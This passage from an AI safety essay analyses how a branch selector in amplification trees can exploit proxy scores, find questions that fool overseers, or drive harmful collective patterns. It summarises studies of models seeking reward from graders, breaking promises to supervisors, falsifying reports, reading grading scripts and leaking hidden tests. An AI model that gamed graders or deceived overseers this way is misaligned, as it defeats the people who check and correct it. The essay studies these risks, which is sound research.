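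The average also depends on the kind of selector. Beirami and colleagues analyze one that draws candidates until one scores above a threshold. If one question in 16 passes, this selector needs 16 draws on average and picks at random from the top sixteenth, as a quantilizer does. Neither it nor the best of 16 can make a question more than 16 times as likely, but it averages the full 4 bits, compared with 2.65 for the best of 16.

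### Seven choices in a row

A selector makes many choices in a tree. Suppose it follows one path down Hugh's seven-level tree, and at each level draws 16 candidate questions and asks the one with the highest score. Suppose also that one question in 10⁹ is harmful. Without selection, the chance of a harmful question on the path is at most about 7 in 10⁹.

With selection, the answer depends on whether the choices higher up carry information about where the harmful questions lie. If they carry none, each new set of 16 candidates is as safe as the first. The chance of asking a harmful question is at most 16 in 10⁹ at each level, so over seven levels it is at most 112 in 10⁹, or about one in 9 million. Even if the selector followed 10,000 such paths, the chance of asking a harmful question on any of them would be at most about 0.1%.

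The outcome can be far worse if the early choices do carry information. Perhaps nearly all the harmful questions lie under one unusual line of inquiry, and the score favors each step toward it. The first choice can then make that part of the tree up to 16 times as likely, the second can add another factor of 16, and so on. The factors multiply, so the bits add up:

| Best-of-16 choices in a row | Most bits added | Average bits added, at most | Limit on the chance that the last question is harmful |
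|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.6 | 16 in 10⁹ |
| 3 | 12 | 7.9 | 4,096 in 10⁹ |
| 5 | 20 | 13.2 | about 0.1% |
| 7 | 28 | 18.5 | about 27% |

The last figure is 16⁷ in 10⁹, or about 0.27. Always asking a particular one-in-10⁹ question would take 29.9 bits. Seven choices supply nearly that much, and more than the 26.6 bits that Christiano felt safe with. Beirami and colleagues prove a matching result for text that a model writes in blocks, with the best of n versions chosen for each block. Their upper bound on the average divergence grows in proportion to the number of choices, while the number of complete texts the process effectively compares grows exponentially.

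These limits assume that the selector sees exactly 16 candidates at each level, that the candidates are independent draws from what Hugh would ask next at that point in the tree, and that the rate of harmful questions without selection is one in 10⁹ at every level. The last assumption is hard to verify, because ten people working at Christiano's pace would have to go about 1,500 years without finding a harmful question to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

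The 27% figure is an upper limit, and a selector can get near it only if the score favors harmful questions and the steps that lead to them. If the score is unrelated to harm, the chance stays at the base rate. If the score penalizes harmful questions, choosing among 16 makes the tree safer than choosing at random, because the selector picks a harmful question only when no other candidate scores higher.

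Even a score that always favors harm will usually fall short of the limit. Suppose reaching a harmful question requires a particular kind of choice at each of the seven levels, and about one candidate in 19 is of that kind. Without selection, all seven choices are of that kind about once in 10⁹ runs. With 16 candidates at each level, at least one is of that kind 57% of the time, so a selector that always picks it reaches the harmful question in about 2% of runs. This is far below the limit of 27% but 20 million times the rate without selection.

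We don't yet know whether early choices carry such information in real trees, but there is evidence that they can in language models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models fail in rare and serious ways. Its method periodically moves the sampling budget toward partial outputs that look more likely to end in the failure, and it is more efficient than plain sampling. That would be unlikely if partial outputs held no clues about the failure. The parallel is loose because the method samples passages of text, not trees of questions, but a selector with the wrong score would exploit the same kind of clue.

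The limit of 4 bits per choice applies to a selector that picks from a few random candidates. A trained policy does not have this limit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) explains that a language model normally gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text, and that training can make behavior common that was almost impossible before. An orchestrator that has learned from thousands of runs could ask a one-in-10⁹ question every time, and counting the candidates it considers in any one run would not reveal how much selection went into that question.

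### What the bits leave out

A selector can be dangerous even if its average divergence from µ is low. For example, a selector might behave exactly like Hugh 99.9% of the time and, the other 0.1%, ask a particular harmful question that Hugh would ask only once in 10⁹ choices. Its average divergence is about 0.02 bits, over 100 times smaller than that of best-of-16 selection. But it asks the harmful question once in every 1,000 choices, at least 62,500 times as often as a single best-of-16 choice could. Christiano's measure reflects this danger because it uses the largest ratio of the selector's probability to µ's, which here is a million, or 19.9 bits.

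Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind about rewards. If the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are unusually common, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while its average divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero. It does so by behaving normally almost always and getting an enormous reward on rare occasions. The reward models they tested seemed to be light-tailed. With a light-tailed reward, a small divergence does limit the gain in average reward, but it still wouldn't rule out one harmful question in 1,000.

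Christiano also suggested a looser version of his measure. It takes the lowest complexity of any distribution within a small distance ε of the selector's, where distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any set of questions. This keeps one odd question from dominating the result. But with ε set at 0.001, the selector that asks a harmful question 0.1% of the time has a complexity of zero, because it is within ε of µ. Using this version to guard against attacks would require setting ε far below the tolerable rate of attacks.

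The larger practical problem is that nobody has defined µ precisely enough to calculate it. The description Christiano gives relies on one person's idea of how he would pick questions at random. Christiano wrote that this could not be the right definition and that he expected a better one. He thought a better definition would require splitting questions so that any small set of subquestions could have come from a much larger set of parent questions, which would make the subquestions reliably lose information. A language model trained on people's questions could stand in for µ, since it can assign a probability to any text, but its estimates would probably be least reliable for very rare questions, which matter most here. The figures for best-of-16 avoid part of this problem because they depend only on how many candidates the selector draws, but turning them into a probability of harm still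 requires the base rate of harmful questions.

The number of bits also doesn't show which direction a selector has moved. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, one of which the scorer wrongly rates as good. One policy moves 0.280 nats from the starting point, but away from the misrated output, whose probability falls from 33% to 15%. Another moves only 0.013 nats, but toward the misrated output, whose probability rises to 40%. A selector under heavy pressure might likewise use its 28 bits to find the one question about welds that Hugh would have missed.

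## What goes wrong when the selector maximizes a proxy score

The harder a selector searches, the more it matters what its score rewards. For the questions amplification is meant to answer, that score can only be a proxy for the quality of the final answer.

### Four scores for a question

Suppose Hugh's bridge has a fatigue crack, which grows a little each time a heavy load crosses. Hugh can afford three subquestions, and a selector picks them from a list of four. Its reward is the average confidence of the answers. The figures are invented:

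| Subquestion | Answerer's confidence | Could the answer change Hugh's verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| What color is the paint? | 0.99 | No |
| Which grade of steel do the drawings specify? | 0.97 | Rarely |
| How heavy is the worst traffic jam? | 0.85 | Sometimes |
| Will the crack reach a dangerous length within ten years? | 0.55 | Yes |

The selector chooses the questions about paint, steel and traffic, for a reward of 0.94. Replacing the paint question with the one about the crack would lower the reward to 0.79, so training discourages it. All three answers are correct, but Hugh approves a bridge that is going to fail. Confidence measures how sure the answerer is, not whether the question was needed, and the question that decides a hard case is often one that nobody can answer with confidence.

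A judge who rates each subquestion would give the one about paint a low score. But the judge has to rate a question before anyone knows how useful its answer will be, so a selector could learn to write questions that only sound thorough. "What would a full review of structural integrity reveal?" sounds more thorough than "Is there a crack in the weld at the third pier?" but gives a worker much less guidance on what to look for.

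The selector could instead follow a model that predicts how much each branch will improve the final answer. If that model was trained on older bridges, where the usual problem was rust, it may keep rating rust questions highly even after the first one has settled the matter. The selector would then spend its budget on those questions first and leave only the remainder for investigating the crack.

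Rewarding the selector for the final answer avoids scoring individual questions. Where the right answer is known, the reward rises only if more final answers are right. But if 95 of every 100 bridges in the training data are safe, a tree that always concludes "safe" is right 95% of the time, even if its selector never asks about cracks. If nobody knows the right answer and a judge grades the final answer instead, the selector can also earn reward by making a wrong answer more convincing.

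### Goodhart's law in the tree

These failures are cases of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it for control. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes four ways this happens, following an earlier paper by Manheim and Garrabrant.

*Regressional* Goodhart happens because the proxy is an imperfect measure of the goal. If the selector picks the question with the highest predicted value out of 16, that prediction is probably too high. Hugh will then get less value than he expected, though usually still more than from a random question. In principle, the designer can correct the overestimate by shrinking noisy predictions toward typical values, but this requires knowing how noisy they are.

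*Causal* Goodhart happens when the proxy is correlated with the goal but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. For example, good bridge reviews may contain many confident answers because the reviewers investigated carefully, but picking questions that get confident answers doesn't make a review careful.

In *extremal* Goodhart, optimization goes outside the range where the proxy tracked the goal. Among questions engineers normally ask, a confident answer may indicate that the question is well posed. But a strong optimizer can find questions no engineer would ask, such as whether steel is a metal, that get perfectly confident but useless answers.

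In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent manipulates the proxy. A worker model with aims of its own could sound certain so that the selector sends it more work. The model and adversary in adversarial IDA might cooperate, which would be another case. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the adversary can also come from the search itself, because a large enough search space is bound to include some options that behave like adversaries.

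Demski and Garrabrant expect the regressional form of Goodhart's law to appear at the lowest level of optimization, followed roughly in order by the causal, extremal and adversarial forms. If so, a selector that passes its tests at 4 bits of selection pressure could still fail at 28 in a way that did not show up in the tests. They also apply the law to Christiano's trees, where a person with many copies to consult could easily start a brute-force search that ends in Goodharting. The person therefore has to know how to split a problem without starting such a search.

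### Rewriting questions for a frozen answerer

*Ask the Right Questions* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2017) describes an early Google experiment that optimized questions for a frozen answerer. The answerer was a model that responds to clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by picking out a phrase from search results. A second model learned, through reinforcement learning, to rewrite the clues. Its reward was the overlap between the answer that came back and the known correct answer. The full system sent the answerer 20 rewrites of each clue, and a third model chose among the answers.

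The score on test questions rose from 34.6 to 45.6. Most of that gain came from having 20 tries, since the same rewriter without reinforcement learning reached 42.9 with its own answer chooser. With only one rewrite per clue, reinforcement learning raised the score from 31.0 to 36.8.

Training changed the language of the questions a great deal. For a clue about the count who wrote *War and Peace* and influenced Gandhi, the rewriter at first produced "Who influenced count wrote war?" After training it produced "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?" Of its top rewrites, 99.8% began with "What is name", which had been very rare before. It repeated key words and sometimes invented new ones, such as "densey" for "dense", which the answerer could still use because it also processed words letter by letter. Buck and colleagues connect these changes to a reward that gave no incentive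 to use human language.

The score was sound because it compared answers with the truth, and the answers did improve. But the questions came to fit the quirks of one answerer, which is a problem for amplification because a person reading them would struggle to tell a harmless quirk from a harmful one. Training could also settle on sending the same meaningless question for every clue, which still earned a decent score because the answerer could often guess a likely answer from the search results alone. A bonus for varied output usually prevented this.

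Current language models write much more fluently, but a selector can drift in other ways. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to split mathematics problems into subquestions. A second model received each problem with its subquestions and made several attempts to solve it. The first model earned a reward if at least one attempt was right and its own output had the required format.

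In one variant, Chen and colleagues dropped the format requirement and rewarded success on a single attempt. The "subquestions" turned into worked solutions. In the only example they give, the problem asked how many students in a class belonged to two clubs, and the text labeled as a subquestion did all the arithmetic and gave the answer, 5. The variant made both changes at once, so it doesn't show which one caused this. The worked solutions also helped less than real subquestions. Average scores on four benchmarks were 38.2 with the full design, 35.3 with this variant and 34.2 without training the splitter.

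If a selector in an amplification tree did this, it would be answering the question itself and passing the result down for a worker to copy. The argument that each node does a small job, the way a careful person would, would then not cover the reasoning that matters. The full design avoided this, producing about two short subquestions per problem with none of the usual phrases that announce an answer. But the subquestions could be very general. One for the club problem was how to apply set theory to the information given, which is little help to a worker who hasn't seen the rest of the problem.

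### Higher confidence, lower accuracy

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, trained a selector on confidence. Many fact-checking systems split a claim into subclaims and check each one separately. The trained policy decides whether to split a subclaim further, while the model that does the splitting and the model that checks the results both stay frozen. The checker's confidence in a subclaim c is

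Conf(c) = |P(True | c) − P(False | c)|

and the policy's reward for a split is the average confidence in the new subclaims minus the confidence in the old one. This seemed a sensible proxy, because confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.88 across the datasets and checkers they examined.

They compared the policy with hand-written methods, including the prompt from FActScore, a widely used measure of factual accuracy. The table gives averages over six settings (three ways of checking and two levels of claim complexity) for claims written by two AI products:

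| Source of the claims | Confidence, FActScore prompt | Confidence, trained policy | Accuracy, FActScore prompt | Accuracy, trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerplexityAI | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| ChatGPT | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Confidence rose by about the same amount on both sets, but accuracy rose on one and fell on the other, so nobody could have told the two cases apart by looking at the reward. In five of the six ChatGPT settings, the trained policy had both the highest confidence and the lowest accuracy of the five methods tested. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy over-optimized for confidence, but they call the effect on ChatGPT claims a negligible improvement in accuracy, and their own figures show a worse result than that.

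Accuracy is a rough measure here. On the more complex ChatGPT claims, several methods scored exactly 0.835, which suggests that the checker gave nearly every claim the same label. Lu and colleagues blame the checker, since these claims are harder and come with fewer references, and they expect gains in confidence to become gains in accuracy with a strong enough checker. That is plausible, but people would use amplification for questions that are difficult for the answerers they have, where the proxy is likely to be weakest.

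### Padding with trivial questions

Another possible score is the share of sub-answers that are true. FActScore does this for long texts by splitting each one into subclaims and reporting the percentage that a reference source supports. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could score 100% by repeating ten times that Biden is a human.

To test the weakness, they trained models to write uninformative or repetitive biographies. Ordinary biographies by the language model Mistral-7B scored 54.0%, while the uninformative ones scored 83.0% and the repetitive ones 78.0%. GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, reached 82.2% with uninformative text. In a second test, they changed about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies into false ones and added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies outscored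 the originals.

Jiang and colleagues trained their models directly on padded text, so their experiment shows that the score is easy to raise, but not that an optimizer would discover padding by itself. When *DnDScore* (2024) removed repeated subclaims from ordinary text, scores mostly changed by less than two percent, though they changed by almost four percent with one way of splitting. A designer who tested the score only on ordinary text could therefore miss the weakness and reasonably conclude that the score was sound.

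A branch selector with this kind of reward could select subquestions such as whether the bridge crosses a river and whether steel is stronger than cardboard. These pointless questions would be like the pointless workers created through spurious parallelism in Kimi's training.

The defense that Jiang and colleagues propose is a filter called Core. It keeps a set of subclaims in which none implies another, and gives each subclaim c the weight

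w(c) = −log P(c | H)

where H is a list of statements that are true of almost anyone, such as "this person exists". A subclaim that follows from H has a weight near zero. With the filter, ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, uninformative ones 36.2% and repetitive ones 21.9%. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses a rubric that gives no credit for trivial subclaims like "1998 exists" and also checks that the subclaims cover every fact in the original sentence.

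Neither safeguard would protect Hugh. A filter for surprise would let through the question about the color of the paint, because nobody can deduce the color from general facts about bridges. Jiang and colleagues also allow for a relevance check, but then a model has to judge relevance, and the selector can learn to choose questions that the model rates highly even when they are irrelevant. A coverage check works for fact-checking because the original sentence contains all the facts to cover. Hugh's question doesn't list the ways a bridge can fail, so a coverage check wouldn't show that the crack is missing.

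### Searching wider with an unreliable scorer

A selector that chooses by predicted value resembles a program that searches among partial solutions. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) studied one such search, called beam search. It keeps k partial solutions, writes k continuations of each, and retains the best k of those k² continuations. They tested three small language models on 5,975 questions about mathematics, science, medicine and logic, with k from 1 (no selection) to 4.

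When the scorer was the model's own confidence in the text, widening the search from 1 to 4 left Qwen's success rate unchanged but lowered Llama's from 59.7% to 54.3% and Mistral's from 42.4% to 38.5%. The same widening raised success rates by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral when the scorer was a model trained to judge whether each step was correct. The standard errors are large (3.4 points for Llama's 54.3%), so either decline alone could be chance, but the contrast between the scorers is clear.

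Dalal and colleagues explain the decline by the luck of the draw. Suppose one candidate in a pool of n is right, its true quality is higher than the others' by Δ, and the scorer adds random noise of size σ to every score. The luckiest of the n − 1 wrong candidates then gains about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) from noise alone. Once that exceeds Δ, the best-looking wrong candidate will tend to outscore the right one. The largest useful pool is therefore

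n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The selector can usefully choose among fewer than three candidates if the gap equals the noise, about eight if the gap is twice the noise, and about 91 if it is three times the noise. Choosing the best of 16 questions, as in Hugh's tree, requires a gap of about 2.3 times the noise. The formula is deliberately pessimistic, because several candidates may be good in practice.

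Noise also can't be the full explanation. If it is equally large and independent for every candidate, the top scorer is still at least as good, on average, as one picked at random. Selection does worse than a random pick only if the scorer's errors favor bad candidates. Confidence scores could easily err this way, since a fluent wrong step may look more natural than an awkward right one. Random errors in a branch selector's score mostly waste effort, but a systematic preference for easy questions makes the tree worse as the selector searches harder.

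Other studies of guided search also find that the scorer limits performance. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) tested beam search with a step scorer on samples of 100 questions. As the search widened, it stayed competitive on the kind of mathematics the scorer was suited to. On olympiad problems and science questions outside the scorer's domain, performance began to fall at widths of about five and three, respectively. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that guided search beat plain repeated sampling on small budgets but lost to it on large ones, because the verifier discarded valid paths.

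Scoring steps may be riskier than scoring finished answers. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) notes that an error in a step's score affects which partial solutions the search extends, as well as which solution it finally selects. A branch selector has the same problem. A low score can close the branch about the crack and, as in adversarial IDA, a closed branch produces nothing that could correct the score.

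### Learning to serve the grader

A selector can learn by trial and error to exploit a scorer's mistakes, without knowing that the scorer exists. A more capable model might learn that it is being scored, work out what the scorer rewards, and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and looks for it in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

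Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that tries to satisfy its users behaves identically to one that tries to satisfy its grader when both favor the same outputs. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave the model false beliefs about conflicting preferences. They trained one copy on invented articles, memos and papers saying that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They trained a second copy on the reverse. If the copies' code differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model is following the grader. They repeated the test with other points of style, and with users or a fictional European law in place of OpenAI's leadership.

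The average gap in the grader's favor across 14 coding evaluations grew between the early and late versions. The gap changed little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership. The increase therefore seems specific to the grader rather than related to authority in general.

The method also works on honesty. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs for its task. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second evaluation, which tempts the model to falsify reports, gave a similar result.

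This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, though it comes from one training run. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that the increase was clear on two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed on the other two. The tendency also varies between models. On one point of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 2 for Kimi K2.5. For versions of these models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on tasks, the gaps were 86 and 15 points.

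None of these tests involved choosing subquestions, so applying the result to branch selectors is an extrapolation. But an orchestrator trained on final results gets the same kind of feedback as o3 did. If it learned to seek high scores from its grader, it could adapt its questions to a new grader as soon as it found out what that grader rewards. Good behavior during a review would then be weak evidence of how it chooses questions when nobody is reviewing them.

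### Scores that are hard to game

One way to avoid this problem is to choose a score that can't rise without real success. For example, a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. Suppose a selector splits a theorem into smaller results, and the checker verifies each of them and the argument that combines them. A badly chosen intermediate result wastes work, but however hard the selector searches, it can't make a false theorem pass unless the checker has a bug. This removes most of the worry about proxy scores for mathematics and for software with a precise specification.

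A proof checker is less helpful for other questions, because it certifies only the statement it receives. Hugh could get a valid proof that the bridge will carry 1,000 tonnes, based on a mathematical model that leaves out a crack in the real bridge. Whether the model includes the crack depends on the questions someone asked beforehand, and the proof checker doesn't score those questions.

Tests of code are easier to game than proofs because they cover a limited number of cases, and a model may find out which ones. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organization that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In their own evaluations, versions of o3 searched for the grading script or tried to read it in up to a third of runs.

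Often only the final answer can be checked. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) points out that when a model is rewarded for matching the known answer, guessing and then verifying the guess is strictly better than giving up, and an answer found by trying possibilities earns the same reward as one the model derived. The paper conjectures that this is why models take such shortcuts on science benchmarks, but doesn't claim to have shown it.

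On a question with an answer key, the shortcut does limited harm, because a right answer is right however the model found it. It becomes a problem when a selector trained on such questions is then used on ones like Hugh's, for which nobody has a key. The selector may have learned to choose subquestions that help a worker guess, and nothing would catch a wrong guess. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* suggests penalizing bad methods as well as wrong answers during training. For most questions, though, a person or a model would have to rate the steps, and the selector can learn to game those ratings too.

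## How selection can find questions that break the overseer

A selector that optimizes a bad score can waste Hugh's budget even when every node in the tree is cooperating. A stronger search might also find an adversarial question, one that makes an otherwise cooperative node answer badly or stop cooperating. Such a question does the most damage when it reaches the overseer, the human or model whose judgment supplies the answers, scores or approval, because the overseer may then record the damage as a success.

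### Three kinds of adversarial question

The idea comes from machine learning. Suppose a model learns to spot bone tumors from one hospital's X-rays, and the hospital's machine gives every image a slight tint. If the model relies on the tint, it will fail at other hospitals, and anyone who knows this can adjust the tint to get the diagnosis they want. Human judgment may have similar weak points, because people developed it on the questions that come up in human lives, and a tree with millions of copies of Hugh would consider many other kinds of questions.

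A graduate student in philosophy who examined this problem in HCH described three classes of adversarial question, one of which is convincing ideological arguments. Texts have led people to give up their goals and adopt radically new ones. The student thought that a carefully chosen person, in a serious frame of mind and on guard against such arguments, would be much less likely to fall for one, and that fitting one into 280 characters would be hard. A commenter replied that the first 280 characters only have to make the reader ask a follow-up question that continues the argument.

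Credible threats are another class. Hugh might run a powerful theorem prover on his model of the world and get back an apparently valid proof that he will suffer terribly unless he gives a certain answer. Choosing a level-headed person helps less here, because such a person may also give in to a threat that seems real. Nobody has come across a convincing argument of this kind, which suggests they are rare among the ideas people have explored, but the tree would explore many more.

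The remaining class covers everything else that an unrestricted search through possible texts could find, including apparent nonsense that affects a reader much as flashing lights can cause a seizure. Nearly all short strings are harmless, but the student thought that some harmful strings probably exist because nobody designed the human brain to withstand every input. Only the ideological arguments have a historical precedent, and the rest is conjecture.

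A question can also stop a person from answering honestly without changing their values. In a commenter's contrived example, Hugh is asked for the capital of France, but he knows that answering "42" will save the world and that any other answer will doom it, so a good person in his position would say "42". A selector might therefore only need to find a question that gives Hugh a false belief about the stakes, rather than one that corrupts him.

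### By chance or by search

The student said that someone who reads library books at random might come across one that converts them to a dangerous idea, but that reading the same number of books recommended by a person who wants to convert them is much more dangerous.

A selector can have the same effect as that adviser without any harmful aim. Suppose one question in a billion makes the overseer give the top rating to whatever comes with it. A tree that asks 10,000 questions at random will include such a question only about once in 100,000 runs, but over 100,000 training runs there is a 63% chance that at least one will appear. If one does, the selector gets an unusually high reward, and training makes that question and similar ones more likely.

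According to the student, Christiano expects deliberate defenses to win as trees grow, because designers can devote extra computing power to defense, while the accidental pressures aren't directed at attack. This argument is reasonable when the tree's questions come from people, but it is much weaker when a selector's reward favors questions that break the overseer, because the selector is then optimized to find attacks.

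An attacker outside the tree could also do the searching. One commenter suggested that a rival AI might find a message that looks innocent but leads a worker to produce an adversarial question. The student had assumed that no such rival would have access to the tree, but that assumption would not hold for an orchestrator that searches the web, as Kimi's does.

### Patterns that repair themselves

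Another commenter thought the comparison with X-rays was misleading. Adversarial inputs are almost impossible to eliminate, but they matter little unless something powerful is searching for them. The commenter thought the more likely failure was an attractor, a state that a system returns to after a small disturbance. In a tree, this would be a pattern of thought that workers pass on to one another and restore whenever it weakens.

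A string of flashing lights that hypnotizes people into copying it makes a poor attractor, because one copying error stops it from working. The commenter expected strong attractors to be exaggerated forms of ordinary human tendencies. For example, if Hugh is a cautious engineer, each of his copies might add a safety margin and ask whether there is some further risk. A copy that receives a question with less emphasis on risk would restore that emphasis. The tree could end up rejecting every bridge, even though nobody attacked it and each copy was only being careful. Such patterns are easier to remove than adversarial inputs, since changing the set-up can eliminate them. The student found the argument convincing and agreed that adversarial questions matter less if nothing in the tree is searching for them.

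Language models do settle into patterns of this kind. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation tended to end in a style particular to that model, whatever the topic. The main evidence is that repeated runs ended similarly, and that the pattern remained when the models had neutral roles instead of opposing ones. The score used to show that these endings are separate proves little, because even two identical sets of endings would pass its threshold. In mixed pairs, some models pulled their partners toward their own style more than others did.

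Ko and Geiping also recount Anthropic's 2025 finding that when copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other, at least 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's tendencies. Nobody had searched for conversations that ended this way. But these were long conversations in which each copy saw everything the other wrote. A worker in a tree may see only one short question, so such patterns are probably less likely to build up there.

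*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports, based on tests with nine language models, that pressure to conform can also drive populations of individually aligned agents into stable misaligned states.

The two accounts of failure combine when a selector optimizes for a score. If Hugh's anxious copies give especially confident answers, a selector rewarded for confidence will favor questions that make them anxious. It can lead the tree into a harmful pattern that is already part of human nature, without having to invent one.

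### Brute force inside the tree

If attractors are the main worry, keeping powerful searches out of the tree would remove most of the danger from adversarial questions. But some problems may require a search. Commenters discussed this under *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a critique by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that includes Christiano's replies.

People sometimes solve a problem in a flash of insight and can't explain how, so nobody can split the work into steps. Christiano suggested that a tree could get the same result by brute force, generating many candidate solutions, perhaps of the kind people would propose, and checking them all. He granted that this introduces powerful optimization, which may find an attack on the process that evaluates the solutions. If Hugh's workers generate a million repair plans for the bridge, the highest-rated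 plan may be one whose description happens to mislead the raters. Christiano added that the evaluation can be much larger than the search, and that the real question is therefore whether amplification can make the evaluator secure enough.

A commenter objected that brute force would be too slow to compete with other methods and would give up a safety advantage, since a more guided search can make dangerous candidates less likely to come up. They also argued that if the tree is just carrying out a search procedure, the alignment of the individual workers doesn't matter as long as they do their jobs faithfully. The result would depend on whether the search was the right procedure to run and whether the function that scores the results is good. The commenter complained that this only moves the alignment problem to how to combine many small computations into a big one, where it seems just as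 hard.

Christiano replied that speed was not a concern, because IDA never runs the full tree. He largely agreed about safety, writing that brute force merely reduces the problem of finding a good solution to the problem of securely evaluating whether a solution is good.

He did give a reason to think that evaluation is the easier problem. Suppose a candidate is a theory that makes good predictions but contains a hidden optimizer with aims of its own. To subvert the tree, the optimizer has to think about how to do it. If the work of understanding those thoughts can be split into small questions, the evaluators can find the thoughts. They would need to run only the sort of searches that the optimizer runs. Those are easier than the search that produced the optimizer, so the checking doesn't need an endless series of further checks.

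Harder problems also require a more secure evaluator. Suppose, with invented figures, that one candidate in a billion is an attack that fools the evaluator. If one in a million is a real solution, a search through a million candidates has a 63% chance of including a real solution and only a 0.1% chance of including an attack. If only one in a trillion is a real solution, the search will turn up about 1,000 attacks for every real solution. Enlarging the evaluator helps only if the added members notice what the others miss, which copies of one person often won't.

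Some researchers doubt that any evaluator can be secure enough. One argues that a system which searches for the plan with the highest grade has an incentive to find plans that fool the grader. This researcher thinks nobody is likely to devise a grading method immune to this, so researchers should abandon such designs. A commenter replied that a careful evaluator could decline to look at a plan directly and return an error if it was still unsure how to judge the plan safely. That would protect the evaluator, but it might return errors on many of the problems people wanted the search for.

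Christiano acknowledged in another discussion that amplification with an exponential search inside it has the same structure as reinforcement learning. He wrote that the difficult part is doing the search without introducing malign optimization. So even if every worker is a faithful copy of Hugh, a tree with an unrestricted search in it could lose the safety advantage it was meant to have over reinforcement learning.

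### Good workers in a bad group

Yudkowsky illustrates this possibility with a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling slips of paper, and the slips that leave the room are fluent replies in Chinese. Searle argued that the system doesn't understand Chinese, while Yudkowsky thinks it can, even though the man doesn't. Yudkowsky adds that the man can't express his own taste in a restaurant order, because he doesn't know that he is ordering. Similarly, Hugh's good intentions can affect only what Hugh understands. If each copy of Hugh handles a fragment of a calculation that none of them can follow, the group may do something that every copy would oppose.

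Christiano replied that misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, and that he aimed to build weak agents without such pressures and combine them without adding any. He agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization, and that this would leave amplification with the problem it started with. He thought the disagreement was about how well people can split up intellectual work, and hoped to settle it with experiments.

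Christiano has described two ways a group of cooperative people could fail. The first is selection among the ideas and habits that spread through the group, since those that spread best may eventually behave like agents with harmful goals. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) mentions a related possibility, that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals distinct from those of any member. The second way is harmful optimization through steps that each seem innocent, as in Christiano's example of the group that starts by asking what the user wants.

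He hoped to deal with the spread of harmful ideas by applying to whole groups the security methods he had designed for individuals. Good sense is not enough to prevent harmful optimization, because the people in the tree would also have to know which kinds of optimization cause trouble and avoid them. He thought this would need theoretical progress that nobody had yet made. A trained branch selector could make both failures more likely. It decides which ideas reach more workers, and it can assemble a sequence of innocent questions because the sequence scores well.

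The critic feared that Christiano's splitting procedure, called meta-execution, could run a harmful program, which would be an extreme case of a group doing what no member intends. The critic thinks the procedure is probably Turing complete, meaning it can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. One record could hold the data and another the current position, while each worker performs a single step. Similarly, attackers can take control of a program by chaining together fragments of its own legitimate code.

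The critic credited William Saunders, another amplification researcher, with a further point. The designers may have to accept that malicious inputs exist and hope they are hard to find. But if each worker sees very little, it is also harder for anyone to notice a malicious input.

Turing completeness alone is not alarming, since every laptop has it. To cause harm, the group also needs a harmful program to run, and ordinary questions from a person like Hugh are unlikely to contain one. A selector that writes the questions and is rewarded whenever they fool the overseer is a more plausible source of such a program.

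### A manager and eight coders

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of AI agents behaves as safely as a single agent running on the same model. In the software tasks, one manager split the job into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message one another. This arrangement resembles an amplification tree with one level of subquestions.

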